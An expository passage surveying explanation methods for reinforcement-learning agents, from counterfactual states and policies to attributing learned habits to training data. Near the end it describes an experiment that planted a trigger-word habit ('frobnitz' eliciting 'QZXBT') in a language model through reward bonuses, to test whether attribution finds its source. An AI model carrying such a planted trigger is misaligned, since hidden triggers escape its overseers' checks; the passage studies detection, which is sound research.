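The first answer is the break-even point between the two routes, since the corridor's $16 - 50p$ exceeds the hall's 12 only when $p < 0.08$. The robot's sensors detect people, though, not collision chances. Suppose the chance is 5 per cent in an empty corridor and rises by 2.5 percentage points for each person, so that ten people make it 30 per cent. With one person the corridor is worth 12.25, and with two it is worth 11. The robot would therefore have taken the corridor if it had held one person instead of ten. "If the corridor had been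 empty" is also true, but someone who heard it might conclude that a single person is enough to send the robot to the hall. This is why most methods look for the smallest change. For a state $s$ and a foil action $a'$, they look for the state $s'$ that solves

$$\min_{s'} \; d(s, s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(s') = a'$$

where $d$ measures how different two states are. The idea comes from work on classifiers, where a typical answer tells a rejected applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if they had earned $500 more.

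One way to find a state in which the agent would have acted differently is to search recorded states, as Hayes and Shah's system does for "why didn't you" questions, but the recordings may not contain a close match. Searching all possible images can find close matches, but they may not show anything that could happen in the game, because invisible changes to a few pixels can alter a network's action.

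### Generating the picture

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained neural networks to draw the changed state for Atari games. Their method works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers. Another network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The numbers then describe the scene but omit whatever decided the action.
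2. A generator learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It needs the probabilities to fill in what the encoder left out.
3. To produce a counterfactual, the method keeps the 16 numbers and gives the generator probabilities that favour the foil.

The method starts from the agent's internal representation of the screen and shifts it gradually towards the foil. A further network keeps the shifted representation close to those the agent really produces. Setting the foil's probability directly to 100 per cent can produce unrealistic images, because the agent rarely has such probabilities.

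In one example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots. The generated screen has one fewer enemy, and according to the caption, the agent would then move right. Other generated images contained errors, such as a Seaquest screen with two submarines when the player has only one.

Thirty people rated how real the Space Invaders images looked, from 1 to 6. Real screens averaged 4.97 and generated ones 4.00. Olson and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant, but a gap of almost a full point gives little reason to think the generated images could be mistaken for real screens.

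A second study tested whether the generated images help people find a fault. One of two Space Invaders agents could not see its own ship, though it scored about as well as the normal one. After watching videos of both, 17 of 30 participants picked out the faulty agent and none could name the fault. After seeing 20 generated examples, 27 picked it out and 60 per cent named the fault. Another 30 people saw the closest matches from 25 million recorded screens instead of generated examples, and the number who picked out the faulty agent fell from 19 to 14, which could be due to chance. Some of the matches looked very different from the original screen, and one hid the fault by showing the ship in a new place.

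### Does the agent really choose the other action?

A counterfactual picture makes a claim that one can check by giving the picture to the agent. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, did this with images from Olson's method. In Space Invaders, the agent took the promised action only 17 or 18 per cent of the time. (The agents normally see four successive frames, and the test repeated one generated frame four times, which may have lowered the figure.)

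The participants in the fault-finding study can't have relied on accurate counterfactuals, since most of the images were probably wrong about the action. But they could still see that the ship never moved in the faulty agent's images, while other objects did. So the study shows that the images were good at revealing what an agent ignores, which is easier than revealing what would make it act differently.

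GANterfactual-RL trains a generator to alter a state so that the agent would choose a different action, much as other models turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. The method groups states by the action the agent takes in them, such as going left or going right, and the generator learns to translate states from one group to another. A second network classifies whether the result looks real and predicts which action it belongs to. The generator is also trained to restore the original state when translating the result back, which discourages unnecessary changes.

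The generated states led to the intended action in 46 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 17 to 28 per cent for Olson's method. Part of the improvement came from removing duplicate screens from the training data and using equal numbers of examples for each action. Without these steps, the figure for one Pac-Man agent fell from 59 to 45 per cent. Even the better method often fails, but a program can catch the failures by running the agent on each image and discarding those that don't lead to the intended action.

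In one study, 81 participants saw five important moments from each of three Pac-Man agents' games and chose the objects that mattered most to each agent. One agent had learned to hunt blue ghosts, another to eat power pills and the third to avoid ghosts. Participants averaged 0.80 out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson's and 1.65 with those from GANterfactual-RL. The GANterfactual-RL score was significantly higher than the other two.

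The participants were no better at choosing which agent should play for them, though. Huber and colleagues point out that choosing well also requires knowing which strategy suits the game. Someone may correctly see that an agent avoids ghosts without realising that hunting blue ghosts earns more points. The pictures did not make participants more satisfied either, and some complained about visual errors.

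### Predicting the state the agent expected

Some agents already have a world model, which can help generate counterfactuals. It is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and the agent uses it to practise without acting in the real environment. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a reverse world model, which learns from the same recordings played backwards. When a user names an action they would have preferred, the world model predicts the state that would have followed it, and the reverse model then predicts what the world would have looked like just before. Because the reverse model learned from the agent's own experience, it tends to produce a situation in which the agent used to take that action.

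The researchers tested this with 70 people, using a simulated robot that makes coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. Someone had tampered with the robot's surroundings, so it failed or wasted time. All participants watched a video and saw four snapshots. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot, showing what the robot had expected. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

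| What had happened | Correct with explanation (%) | Correct without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removed an object the robot didn't need | 27 | 3 |
| Someone moved a necessary object | 86 | 33 |
| Something blocked a necessary object | 62 | 27 |
| Someone removed a necessary object | 84 | 42 |
| All four cases | 65 | 27 |

The explanation group also reported more trust, more satisfaction and less mental effort, and took about as long as the others.

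The effect is large, but the experiment's task suited this method unusually well. Singh and colleagues trained each robot in a single unchanging world so that any alteration would confuse it. The picture of what the robot expected therefore closely resembled the world before the tampering, and participants could find the answer by comparing two images. An ordinary photograph of the original kitchen might have helped as much, but the study did not test this. It also does not report how often the robot would have taken the preferred action in the predicted state. The results are good evidence that people can use such pictures to find what has changed around a robot, but weaker evidence that they learn how it makes decisions in general.

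### A state can look close and be out of reach

All of these methods measure closeness by appearance or learn it from recorded images. In their review of counterfactuals, Gajcin and Dusparic argue that a definition made for classifiers cannot be applied unchanged to agents, which act in sequence and have goals and plans. A robot on one side of a wall has almost the same coordinates as a robot on the other side, but it may need 30 steps to get there. Conversely, one press of a light switch changes nearly every pixel in its camera image. For a user who wants advice on how to get a different action, the number of steps needed to reach the other state matters more than the number of pixels that change.

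Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from the present state $x$ to a state $x'$ where the agent would choose the foil $a'$. They score each sequence on three criteria, and lower scores are better:

$$\text{Reachability} = \text{length of } A$$

$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - \prod_{a \in A} P(a)$$

$$\text{Stochastic certainty} = 1 - P\big(\text{the agent chooses } a' \text{ after } A\big)$$

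$P(a)$ is how likely the agent is to take each action along the way, estimated from its Q-values. It keeps the explanation consistent with the agent's usual behavior. Suppose an agent can open a door with a red key or a blue one and prefers the blue. The explanation "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" would mislead someone about what the agent normally does, even if it is true. The last criterion accounts for chance events. For example, if trees can regrow while an agent walks to a clear spot, the agent may no longer choose to shoot when it arrives.

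RACCER adds the three scores with adjustable weights. A tree search, like those in game-playing programs, tries out sequences of actions in a simulator and returns the best state in which the agent chooses $a'$. The first two criteria overlap and so penalise long paths twice, because every extra action also multiplies the product by a number below 1. If each action has a probability of 0.8, a path of three actions has a fidelity score of 0.49 and a path of six has a score of 0.74.

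The main test was a small grid where an agent has to line up with a dragon and shoot it. All of RACCER's states led to the foil action and were possible under the rules. Of GANterfactual-RL's states, 58 per cent led to the foil action and 76 per cent were possible. But RACCER found an answer for only 75 per cent of the questions. In about two thirds of the failures, a well-trained agent would never have taken the foil action, such as moving left when the dragon is at the far right. It is reasonable to give no answer in those cases, though a user would need to be told why.

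GANterfactual-RL also scored close to 1, the worst possible value, on all three of RACCER's criteria. These scores are weaker evidence against the method than they appear, because any state that a limited search could not reach automatically received a 1.

The user study found a smaller difference. The 63 people who saw RACCER's explanations then predicted the agents' actions correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the 58 who saw GANterfactual-RL's. The difference was statistically significant, but every participant saw explanations, so the study can't show how much either method taught them. When asked which of two agents would be cheaper or faster, the groups were right 53 and 59 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

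### What would have happened in this run

RACCER's explanations describe states the agent could still reach, but after an accident people usually want to know what someone should have done earlier. Suppose a half-trained robot enters the crowded corridor and hits a person. If it had taken the hall, it would certainly have delivered the parcel, because nothing in the hall depends on chance. The return would have been 12 instead of −34.

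Suppose the robot could also have driven through the corridor slowly, with a collision chance of 0.1 instead of 0.3. Would it still have hit someone on this occasion? The 0.1 is the chance for slow runs in general, but the question is about a run in which the robot had bad luck and hit someone at normal speed.

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, answer such questions with a structural causal model. It treats the next state as a fixed function of the present state, the action and a random input $U_t$ that stands for luck:

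$$S_{t+1} = g(S_t, A_t, U_t)$$

The method works out which values of the random variable $U_t$ could have produced the observed run, changes the action, and recalculates the result using those same values.

The answer depends on how luck at one speed is related to luck at the other. Here are three possibilities for the robot:

| Assumption about luck | Chance that the slow robot would also have crashed |
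|---|---|
| Every crash at low speed would also have happened at normal speed | $0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33$ |
| Luck at the two speeds is unrelated | 0.1 |
| Anyone in the way at normal speed would have been clear of the slow robot | 0 |

All three assumptions fit the same MDP, with a collision chance of 0.3 at normal speed and 0.1 at low speed. No amount of data from ordinary runs can show which one is correct, because the robot cannot drive through the same moment at both speeds.

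Tsirtsis and his co-authors choose the Gumbel-Max model, which earlier work had introduced for this purpose:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s} \big\{ \log P(s \mid S_t, A_t) + U_{t,s} \big\}$$

Each possible next state gets a score based on its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest score occurs. For the robot, this gives the answer of 0.33. The model also has a property called counterfactual stability, which means the observed result stays the same unless the change makes it less likely relative to another result. A robot that got through safely at normal speed would therefore also have got through at low speed. But a slow robot might still be in the corridor when someone steps out of a door, when a faster one would already have passed.

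*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that explanations based on Gumbel-Max may be unreliable because it is only one of many causal models that fit a given MDP. One alternative is to report the range of answers across all compatible models, which for the slow robot is 0 to 0.33. This avoids assuming a particular causal model, but the same paper notes that the ranges are often very wide and sometimes run from 0 to 1.

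### The smallest change to the actions

With a causal model in place, the next task is to find the best alternative run that differs from the observed one in at most $k$ actions. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest average reward obtainable in the last $r$ steps from state $s$ with $c$ changes left. If $\hat a$ is the action observed at that step and $P_\tau$ gives the transition probabilities after taking the run's luck into account, then

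$$h(s,r,c) = \max \begin{cases} R(s,\hat a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s, \hat a)\, h(s', r-1, c) \\[4pt] \max_{a \neq \hat a} \big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s', r-1, c-1) \big] \end{cases}$$

The top line keeps the observed action, and the bottom line uses up one change. The algorithm starts with the last step and works backwards, so it doesn't have to try every combination of changes.

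Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this to 73 patients who had each received 10 to 20 weekly sessions of therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was one of 11 session themes. According to the model, allowing three sessions to have a different theme would have improved the outcome by more than 3 per cent for only a fifth of the patients. For one patient, the average improvement was 9.5 per cent. The main suggestion for this patient was to replace some sessions on changing thought patterns with sessions on becoming more active, starting when the depression was getting worse. A psychologist from the original trial considered this sensible, because sessions on changing thought patterns are very hard for people with severe symptoms.

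Her opinion supports the advice for this patient but can't confirm what would have happened. Besides making the assumption about luck, the model represents each patient only by a severity score. A therapist may have chosen a theme because of something the score doesn't capture, and the model's estimate of the theme's effect would then be wrong. The researchers say that the value of the explanations depends crucially on the causal model, and they suggest trying other models and showing the results to therapists.

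### Advice that someone could have followed

A simulator offers another way to rerun past events. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) describes a car that crashes into the one in front. The crash would not have happened if the car had been in the lane to its left or right, and these two counterfactual states look equally good. However, the car could only have moved right, because another vehicle occupied the left lane. Discovering this requires looking at the moments before the crash.

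ACTER takes the last $k$ actions before a failure and searches for a similar sequence that avoids it, using these criteria:

- Validity: the new sequence avoids the failure when the simulator repeats all the chance events of the original run.
- Proximity: each action changes as little as possible.
- Sparsity: few actions change.
- Stochastic uncertainty: the sequence also works when chance events turn out differently.
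- Recency: changes come shortly before the failure.

The paper distinguishes validity from stochastic uncertainty with the example of a plant that dies in sunny weather. Extra water might have saved it, so the advice to water it more is valid, but the user also needs to know whether that would work in other weather. Sparsity and recency help exclude useless answers, such as that a car would not have crashed if it had never set off.

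The criteria can conflict, because the most reliable way to avoid a crash may require many changes. ACTER therefore uses an evolutionary algorithm that keeps several good compromises, so one user can choose to slow down and another to change lanes. Unlike Tsirtsis's method, it handles continuous actions such as steering angles, and the user can define failure as something other than a low reward.

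The problem of the three kinds of luck remains when a simulator replays chance events, because the programmer has already chosen one kind, perhaps without noticing, by deciding how the simulator uses its random numbers. If the other drivers follow recorded paths, for example, they won't react when the car changes lanes earlier. ACTER's answer is exact for the simulator, but its accuracy for a real road depends on how well the simulator matches that road.

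### A test on bike sharing

Most of these experiments use games or small grids. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that applies counterfactual methods to systems that adjust themselves as conditions change. The test case is a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme, with five stations and 38 state variables, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. At each step, the agent decides how many bikes to move and between which stations. It loses 100 points for each bike a customer wants but can't get, and 0.01 for each bike moved.

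EARL includes a version of GANterfactual-RL that takes numbers instead of images as input, and three versions of RACCER. The original RACCER uses tree search. RACCER-Advance searches for future actions with an evolutionary algorithm, and RACCER-Rewind does the same for past actions. These methods were compared on 100 states where the choice of action mattered a lot.

| Method | Training time (s) | Time per explanation (s) | Plausible states (%) | State variables changed (%) |
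|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 50,000 | under 0.001 | 82 | 69 |
| RACCER | 0 | 191 | 100 | 31 |
| RACCER-Advance | 0 | 35 | 100 | 57 |
| RACCER-Rewind | 0 | 71 | 100 | 59 |

The generative method is the only one fast enough for a live conversation, but almost a fifth of the states it generated were impossible, for instance because a station held more bikes than it had room for. The RACCER methods avoid this by visiting states in the simulator, but they need a simulator that can restart from any chosen moment. The researchers had to add this feature to the bike-sharing program.

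None of the answers is short. Even the original RACCER changed 31 per cent of the variables, about 12 of 38, and an operator who sees 12 changes still doesn't know which of them mattered. The question was also easier than a real "why not" question, because any different action counted as a success, even moving six bikes instead of seven. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users, which they name as a limitation.

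### The smallest change to the policy

The remaining possibility is to leave the world alone and change the agent. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, ask what is the least one could change about a policy to make it perform at a chosen level. Their method, COUNTERPOL, looks for the policy

$$\pi_{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; \big| J_\pi - R_{\text{target}} \big| + k\, D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

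$J_\pi$ is the average return of policy $\pi$, and $R_{\text{target}}$ is the return the user asks about. The second term measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from those of the original policy $\pi_0$, and $k$ sets the weight of this term.

Suppose a badly trained robot always takes the corridor, which is crowded on one trip in five. Its average return is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 13.5 = 11$. Switching to the hall gains 11 on a crowded trip and loses 1.5 on an empty one, so the robot should change only what it does in a crowd. If it takes the hall on a share $q$ of crowded trips, its average rises by $0.2 \times 11 \times q = 2.2q$. To reach an average of 12, it needs $q \approx 0.45$. This result shows that the policy loses reward on crowded trips, although choosing a route at random in a crowd would not be a desirable way to fix it.

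COUNTERPOL estimates a policy's average return from rollouts and adjusts the network step by step until that return is close to a target. In LunarLander, the original policy had an average return of 50, and its lander descended slowly at first, then quickly, and landed near the right-hand flag. With a target of 100, the lander came down more evenly and landed between the flags, while with a target of 0 it dropped in free fall and landed outside them. A two-legged robot that originally walked on one knee stood up straighter when the target was higher and dragged itself along when it was lower.

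The penalty often keeps the policy too close to the original, $\pi_0$, to reach the target. COUNTERPOL therefore replaces $\pi_0$ with the latest policy every few steps and measures distance from that policy instead. This lets the policy change as much as it needs to, but weakens the claim that the change is minimal, because the penalty no longer measures the total distance from the original. In one CartPole test, the method replaced the reference policy about 1,340 times on average. Deshmukh and colleagues judge from the recordings that the new policies still resemble the old ones.

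They also prove that if the target is the highest possible return, the method is equivalent to trust-region training, a common way of training agents in small steps. The explanation of how to do better is then a better-trained agent, which the user has to compare with the original to learn anything. Rachum and colleagues add that several policies may be equally close to the original, so the method may show only one of several possible remedies. The weight $k$ also needs adjusting for each task, and it ranged from 1 to 100,000 in the experiments.

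A target return is a blunt way to ask about a particular fault. An operator may want to know what would stop a car from speeding up behind other vehicles, whatever its overall score. Rachum and his co-authors propose replacing $J_\pi$ with a behaviour measure $m(\pi)$ and the target return with a target level $m^*$:

$$\pi_{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; \big| m(\pi) - m^* \big| + k\, D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

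The result might be that the car should slow down more often when the vehicle ahead is close and otherwise drive as before. The calculation would also be simpler, because a behaviour measure depends only on the policy's action probabilities in chosen situations and needs no new rollouts. This version, which has not yet been built, would identify the smallest correction to a habit but not the training experiences that produced the habit.

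## Why a recurring behaviour was learned

Some recurring behaviours need explaining even though no single action in them does. One example is a music recommender that plays *The Final Countdown* for a tenth of all requests.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the models behind ChatGPT began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. One goblin in an answer did no harm, but use of the word rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. To explain a habit like this, one has to specify it exactly and then find out what in training produced it.

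### Giving a habit a number

The behaviour measure that Rachum and colleagues propose, which scores how strongly a policy shows a habit, can be any function of the form

$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies. The definition is meant to fit four properties of behaviour, which they draw from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of dispositions:

- Action-based: a behaviour consists of actions the agent tends to choose.
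- Recurring: it happens in many episodes.
- Graded: a policy can show it strongly, weakly or anywhere in between.
- Limited in scope: only some situations, or some parts of the action, are relevant to it.

For the delivery robot, a natural measure is the average probability of entering the corridor when it is crowded:

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{crowd}}}\left[\pi(\text{corridor} \mid o)\right]$$

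$\mathcal{D}_{\text{crowd}}$ is a fixed set of observations from the fork, all showing a crowd. A robot that always takes the hall when it sees a crowd scores 0, and one that enters the corridor three times in ten scores 0.3.

The formula doesn't include collisions, so if people got better at jumping out of the way, the robot would hit fewer of them but its score would stay the same. Because calculating the score doesn't require rollouts, luck doesn't affect it, and one can calculate how a small change to each weight in the network would affect the score. Together, these effects are called the gradient, and some of the methods for tracing habits depend on it.

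A measure can also express a contrastive question. The difference $\pi(\text{hall} \mid \text{crowded}) - \pi(\text{hall} \mid \text{empty})$ measures how much the crowd affects the robot's choice and is 1 for the fully trained robot.

A measure can easily fail to match the habit exactly. Rachum and colleagues suggest measuring tailgating as one minus the probability of slowing down when another car is close ahead. A driver that always changes lanes to overtake would get the maximum score, although it never tailgates. The observations are also difficult to choose. One policy may start overtaking 20 metres behind a car and another at 10 metres, so a measure based on the 20-metre scene would miss the second policy's habit. Policies may also act arbitrarily in situations they never reach. Finally, overtaking takes several actions in a row, and a measure would have to combine them.

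### A driver that learns to crash

The paper's main example is a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The car loses 1 point for a collision and earns up to 0.4 per step for speed and 0.1 for keeping to the right. In the first million steps of training, it learned to slow down and move to the right-hand lane. Its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37 over those steps and reached 0.85 by four million. The car then learned to speed up and began to crash more often.

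To measure this habit, Rachum and colleagues picked six scenes in which moving left, moving right or accelerating had led to a crash two steps later, with two scenes for each action. They then averaged the probability that the policy would repeat the dangerous action. Six scenes can't represent every way of crashing, and the paper presents this measure as only one of many that would work.

The researchers' own explanation for the crashes is that the extra reward for speed outweighs the extra penalties; they didn't get it from an explanation method. The paper poses the problem of explaining behaviour and works out in theory how three existing methods could be adapted to it, but doesn't implement or test the adaptations. One is the version of COUNTERPOL described earlier. The other two use $m(\pi)$ in SVERL, to show which observations a habit depends on, and in a method that scores training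 experience, to show what produced the habit.

### Leaving out part of the data

The most direct test of whether an experience caused a recurring behaviour is to retrain the agent without that experience. This is simplest in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from stored runs, so removing one run leaves the others unchanged.

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, look for the smallest set of runs, or trajectories, whose absence would change the agent's action in a given state. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they work with groups of similar runs:

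1. A neural network turns each run into a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. A clustering algorithm groups runs with similar summaries.
3. The method computes a summary of the whole dataset, and of the dataset without each group.
4. It trains a new agent without each group, keeping all other settings the same.
5. It finds the groups whose omission changes the action most. If several tie, it picks the one whose omission changes the summary of the dataset least.

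Suppose the delivery robot learned from stored trips, and one group contains all the crashes in crowds. Without that group, every trip through a crowd ends in a delivery. The robot retrained on the remaining trips values the crowded corridor at 16 and takes it, so the method attributes the original robot's choice of the hall to the crashes.

Now suppose the crashes form two equal groups, one from mornings and one from afternoons. If either group were removed, the crowded corridor would still be worth only about 7, and the robot would still take the hall. The two groups together explain the action, but the algorithm would select a single group anyway, because all groups tie when removing any one of them leaves the action unchanged.

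Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on a grid world with 60 runs, the submarine game Seaquest with 717, and the running robot HalfCheetah with 1,000. In the grid world, the method attributed one rightward move partly to runs that never passed through the cell where the agent made it. This is plausible because what an agent learns about a distant goal affects its choices on the way there.

The Seaquest results are harder to interpret because the retrained agent chose a different action from the original in about 90 per cent of states, whichever of the eight groups was left out. A changed action is therefore weak evidence that the omitted group in particular was responsible. Two groups together received 57 per cent of the attributions, and they were also the two whose omission changed the summary of the dataset least. The estimated return was slightly higher when either was left out (87.3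 and 89.2) than with the full data (86.0). Removing the same number of runs at random would help show how much of the change was due to a particular group.

In a study, ten people who knew the grid world well picked the method's run as the best explanation 70 per cent of the time. Their agreement with the method is weak evidence, since they were also guessing at the cause.

Two attempts to reproduce the work reached different conclusions. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, found that the claims mostly held in the grid world but held only partly, or not at all, in more complex tasks. Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, judged the method effective in all three original environments, though people found its explanations harder to interpret in the more complex ones.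 I would trust the method in small tasks, but in larger ones I would want to check it against random removals.

A long run can also contain several behaviours. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides stored runs into segments, finds recurring patterns among them, and attributes each action to a pattern. But the user can't name a behaviour and ask where it came from. To find out, one could use Deshmukh's method, compute $m(\pi)$ for every retrained agent, and see which omission changes it most. For the robot, leaving out the crashes would raise $m(\pi)$ from 0 to 1.

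### Habits that trade one goal for another

Some agents have several objectives, and users set the weight of each. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) ask which behaviours produce an agent's balance between its objectives. They record 25 runs of a trained agent for each set of weights, cut the runs into 20-step segments and group similar segments. They then train a small agent on all the segments, as a stand-in for the original, and further agents that each leave out one group.

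The clearest result came from a HalfCheetah agent that gave equal weight to speed and energy efficiency. The table shows the returns for each objective.

| Training data | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without group 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without group 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without group 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Removing group 0 made the robot faster and less economical, while removing group 2 did the opposite. The recordings fit these results, as group 0 contains small, slow hops and group 2 contains long, fast strides.

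TREX scores each group by how differently its removal affects the two objectives, so a group that helps both can score close to zero. In one test with a four-legged robot, removing a group of fast diagonal runs lowered the distance travelled in both directions by 13 to 14 per cent, but the group scored only 0.004.

The results are less clear elsewhere. When the HalfCheetah agent put three quarters of the weight on speed, removing any one group changed either return by less than 5 per cent. The stand-in can also differ from the agent it represents. For a swimming robot with equal weights, the stand-in's return for speed was 100, while the original agent's was 130. That gap is about as large as the effect of removing two of the three groups.

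TREX also differs from Deshmukh's method in that its segments come from an agent that has already been trained. It can therefore show which of the agent's behaviours a copy needs to reach the same balance, but not which experiences taught the agent those behaviours. If the delivery robot avoids the corridor because of an early crash, TREX can't identify that crash because it won't be in the robot's later runs.

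### Scoring the agent's own experience

Most of the agents in earlier sections gather data as they learn, and retraining them once for every record of experience would be far too slow. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, instead estimate each record's effect from gradients. They study PPO, a widely used algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, the agent collects a batch of records with its current policy, then updates the policy several times using that batch.

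Each record includes a state, an action and an estimate $\hat A$ of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average in that state. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The score for record $z_i$ is

$$I_i = \left\langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}(\theta, z_i) \right\rangle$$

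Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}$ is the quantity that training is meant to increase. The first gradient is the direction that would most increase $f$, the target to be explained. The second is the direction in which the record pushes the weights. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The record pushes the target up if the score is positive and down if it is negative.

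Hu and colleagues use two targets: an estimate of the return, and $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ for a particular action in a particular state. Rachum and colleagues propose using $m(\pi)$ instead.

Suppose the delivery robot's policy has just two weights. The first affects its preference for the corridor at all times, and the second only when there is a crowd. Both start at zero, so the robot takes each route half the time. With the probability of entering a crowded corridor as the target, $\nabla_\theta m = (0.25, 0.25)$, and the scores are as follows:

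| Corridor trip | Advantage | Push on the two weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded, collision | −40.5 | (−20.3, −20.3) | −10.1 |
| Crowded, delivery | +9.5 | (4.8, 4.8) | +2.4 |
| Empty, collision | −46.8 | (−23.4, 0) | −5.8 |
| Empty, delivery | +3.3 | (1.6, 0) | +0.4 |

The first weight affects the robot's behaviour in both empty and crowded corridors, so a collision in the empty corridor makes the robot less likely to enter a crowded one. A collision in a crowd can also teach it to avoid the corridor even when it is empty.

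### What the scores revealed

Hu and colleagues tracked which training records most influenced an agent in the highway simulator to choose "slower" when close behind another car. Early in training, these were records where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, they came mostly from states similar to the target, with the car close behind another. Near the end of training, most influence scores were close to zero and showed no clear pattern. The same phases appeared in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm. Of the study's analyses, this one comes closest to explaining a habit, although its target was still one action in one state.

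Many of the records that most reduced the return had badly wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid with holes in it, some moves away from the goal had positive estimates and some moves towards it had negative ones.

Hu and colleagues tested the scores by removing records scored as harmful. Across six tasks, agents that learned from the filtered data needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds to match ordinary training, while removing records at random made training worse. This is good evidence that the scores can identify records that hold learning back, even though the researchers tried several filtering rates for each task and reported the best. It is weaker evidence that the scores can explain a habit, because the filter targeted the return, and nobody removed the records that supposedly taught a particular behaviour to see whether it went away.

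### What one round of training leaves out

The scores measure a record's effect only in the round in which the agent collected it. Suppose the robot crashes on its first trip through the empty corridor and avoids it from then on. The score includes the crash's direct effect on the weights, but not the effect of missing the safe deliveries the robot would otherwise have made there. Those missing trips may explain most of the habit, since a few of them could have corrected what the robot learned from the crash. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their scores don't have a clear counterfactual meaning.

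Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend the calculation over several rounds. They ask how the final policy would differ if one record had been missing from one update and training had then continued. Instead of retraining, they estimate the resulting change $\Delta$ in the weights and carry it forward through each later update:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = A\,\Delta_{\text{previous}} + B\,\Delta_{\text{start of round}}$$

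$A$ describes how a change in the weights alters the next update on the same data, and $B$ describes how it alters the data the agent collects for that round.

Scoring a record over several rounds instead of one can reverse the result. In LunarLander, two records of the agent steadying its craft looked harmful within one round but turned out helpful over several. Single-round scores also tended to overestimate the long-term value of records from late in an episode.

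To check the estimates, Liu and colleagues removed sets of records, retrained for two rounds with newly collected data, and compared the results with the predictions. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the predictions and results were in the same order.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores without later effects | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| With effects on later updates | 0.191 | 0.218 |
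| With effects on later updates and data | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Including later updates helped, but including changes in the data made almost no difference. The result for data may not hold for the robot, because two rounds leave little time for a missing experience to have an effect, and a robot that stops using a corridor changes its data drastically. Liu and colleagues also say that the effect on data may be larger in other settings. Even the best correlations are low, so I would use these scores to choose which experiences to investigate, not as proof of what caused a habit.

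### Habits in language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, treating the prompt as the state and the response as a sequence of actions. Hu and colleagues applied their filter while training GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text. Dropping about half the responses in each round cut the total running time to roughly a quarter of what it had been. On a similar task, Liu and colleagues' method was more than three times as fast as ordinary training. These experiments show that the scores can speed up training towards a chosen goal, but not that they can find the source of an unwanted habit.

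*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested this by planting a habit in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model first saw ten examples linking the nonsense word "frobnitz" to the reply "QZXBT". During reinforcement learning, some responses containing that reply then earned a bonus. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the bonus-earning responses and retraining lowered the rate of the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect. The bonus therefore strengthened the habit, and the question was whether gradient scores could identify the responses responsible.

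They could not do so reliably. About 40 per cent of the responses the scores ranked highest had earned a bonus, compared with 9 per cent by chance, but ranking training steps by the size of their gradient, without specifying any habit, did about as well. The algorithm learns only when responses to the same prompt earn different rewards, and the bonus creates such differences. Large gradients therefore showed when the model was learning, without identifying the habit it was picking up.

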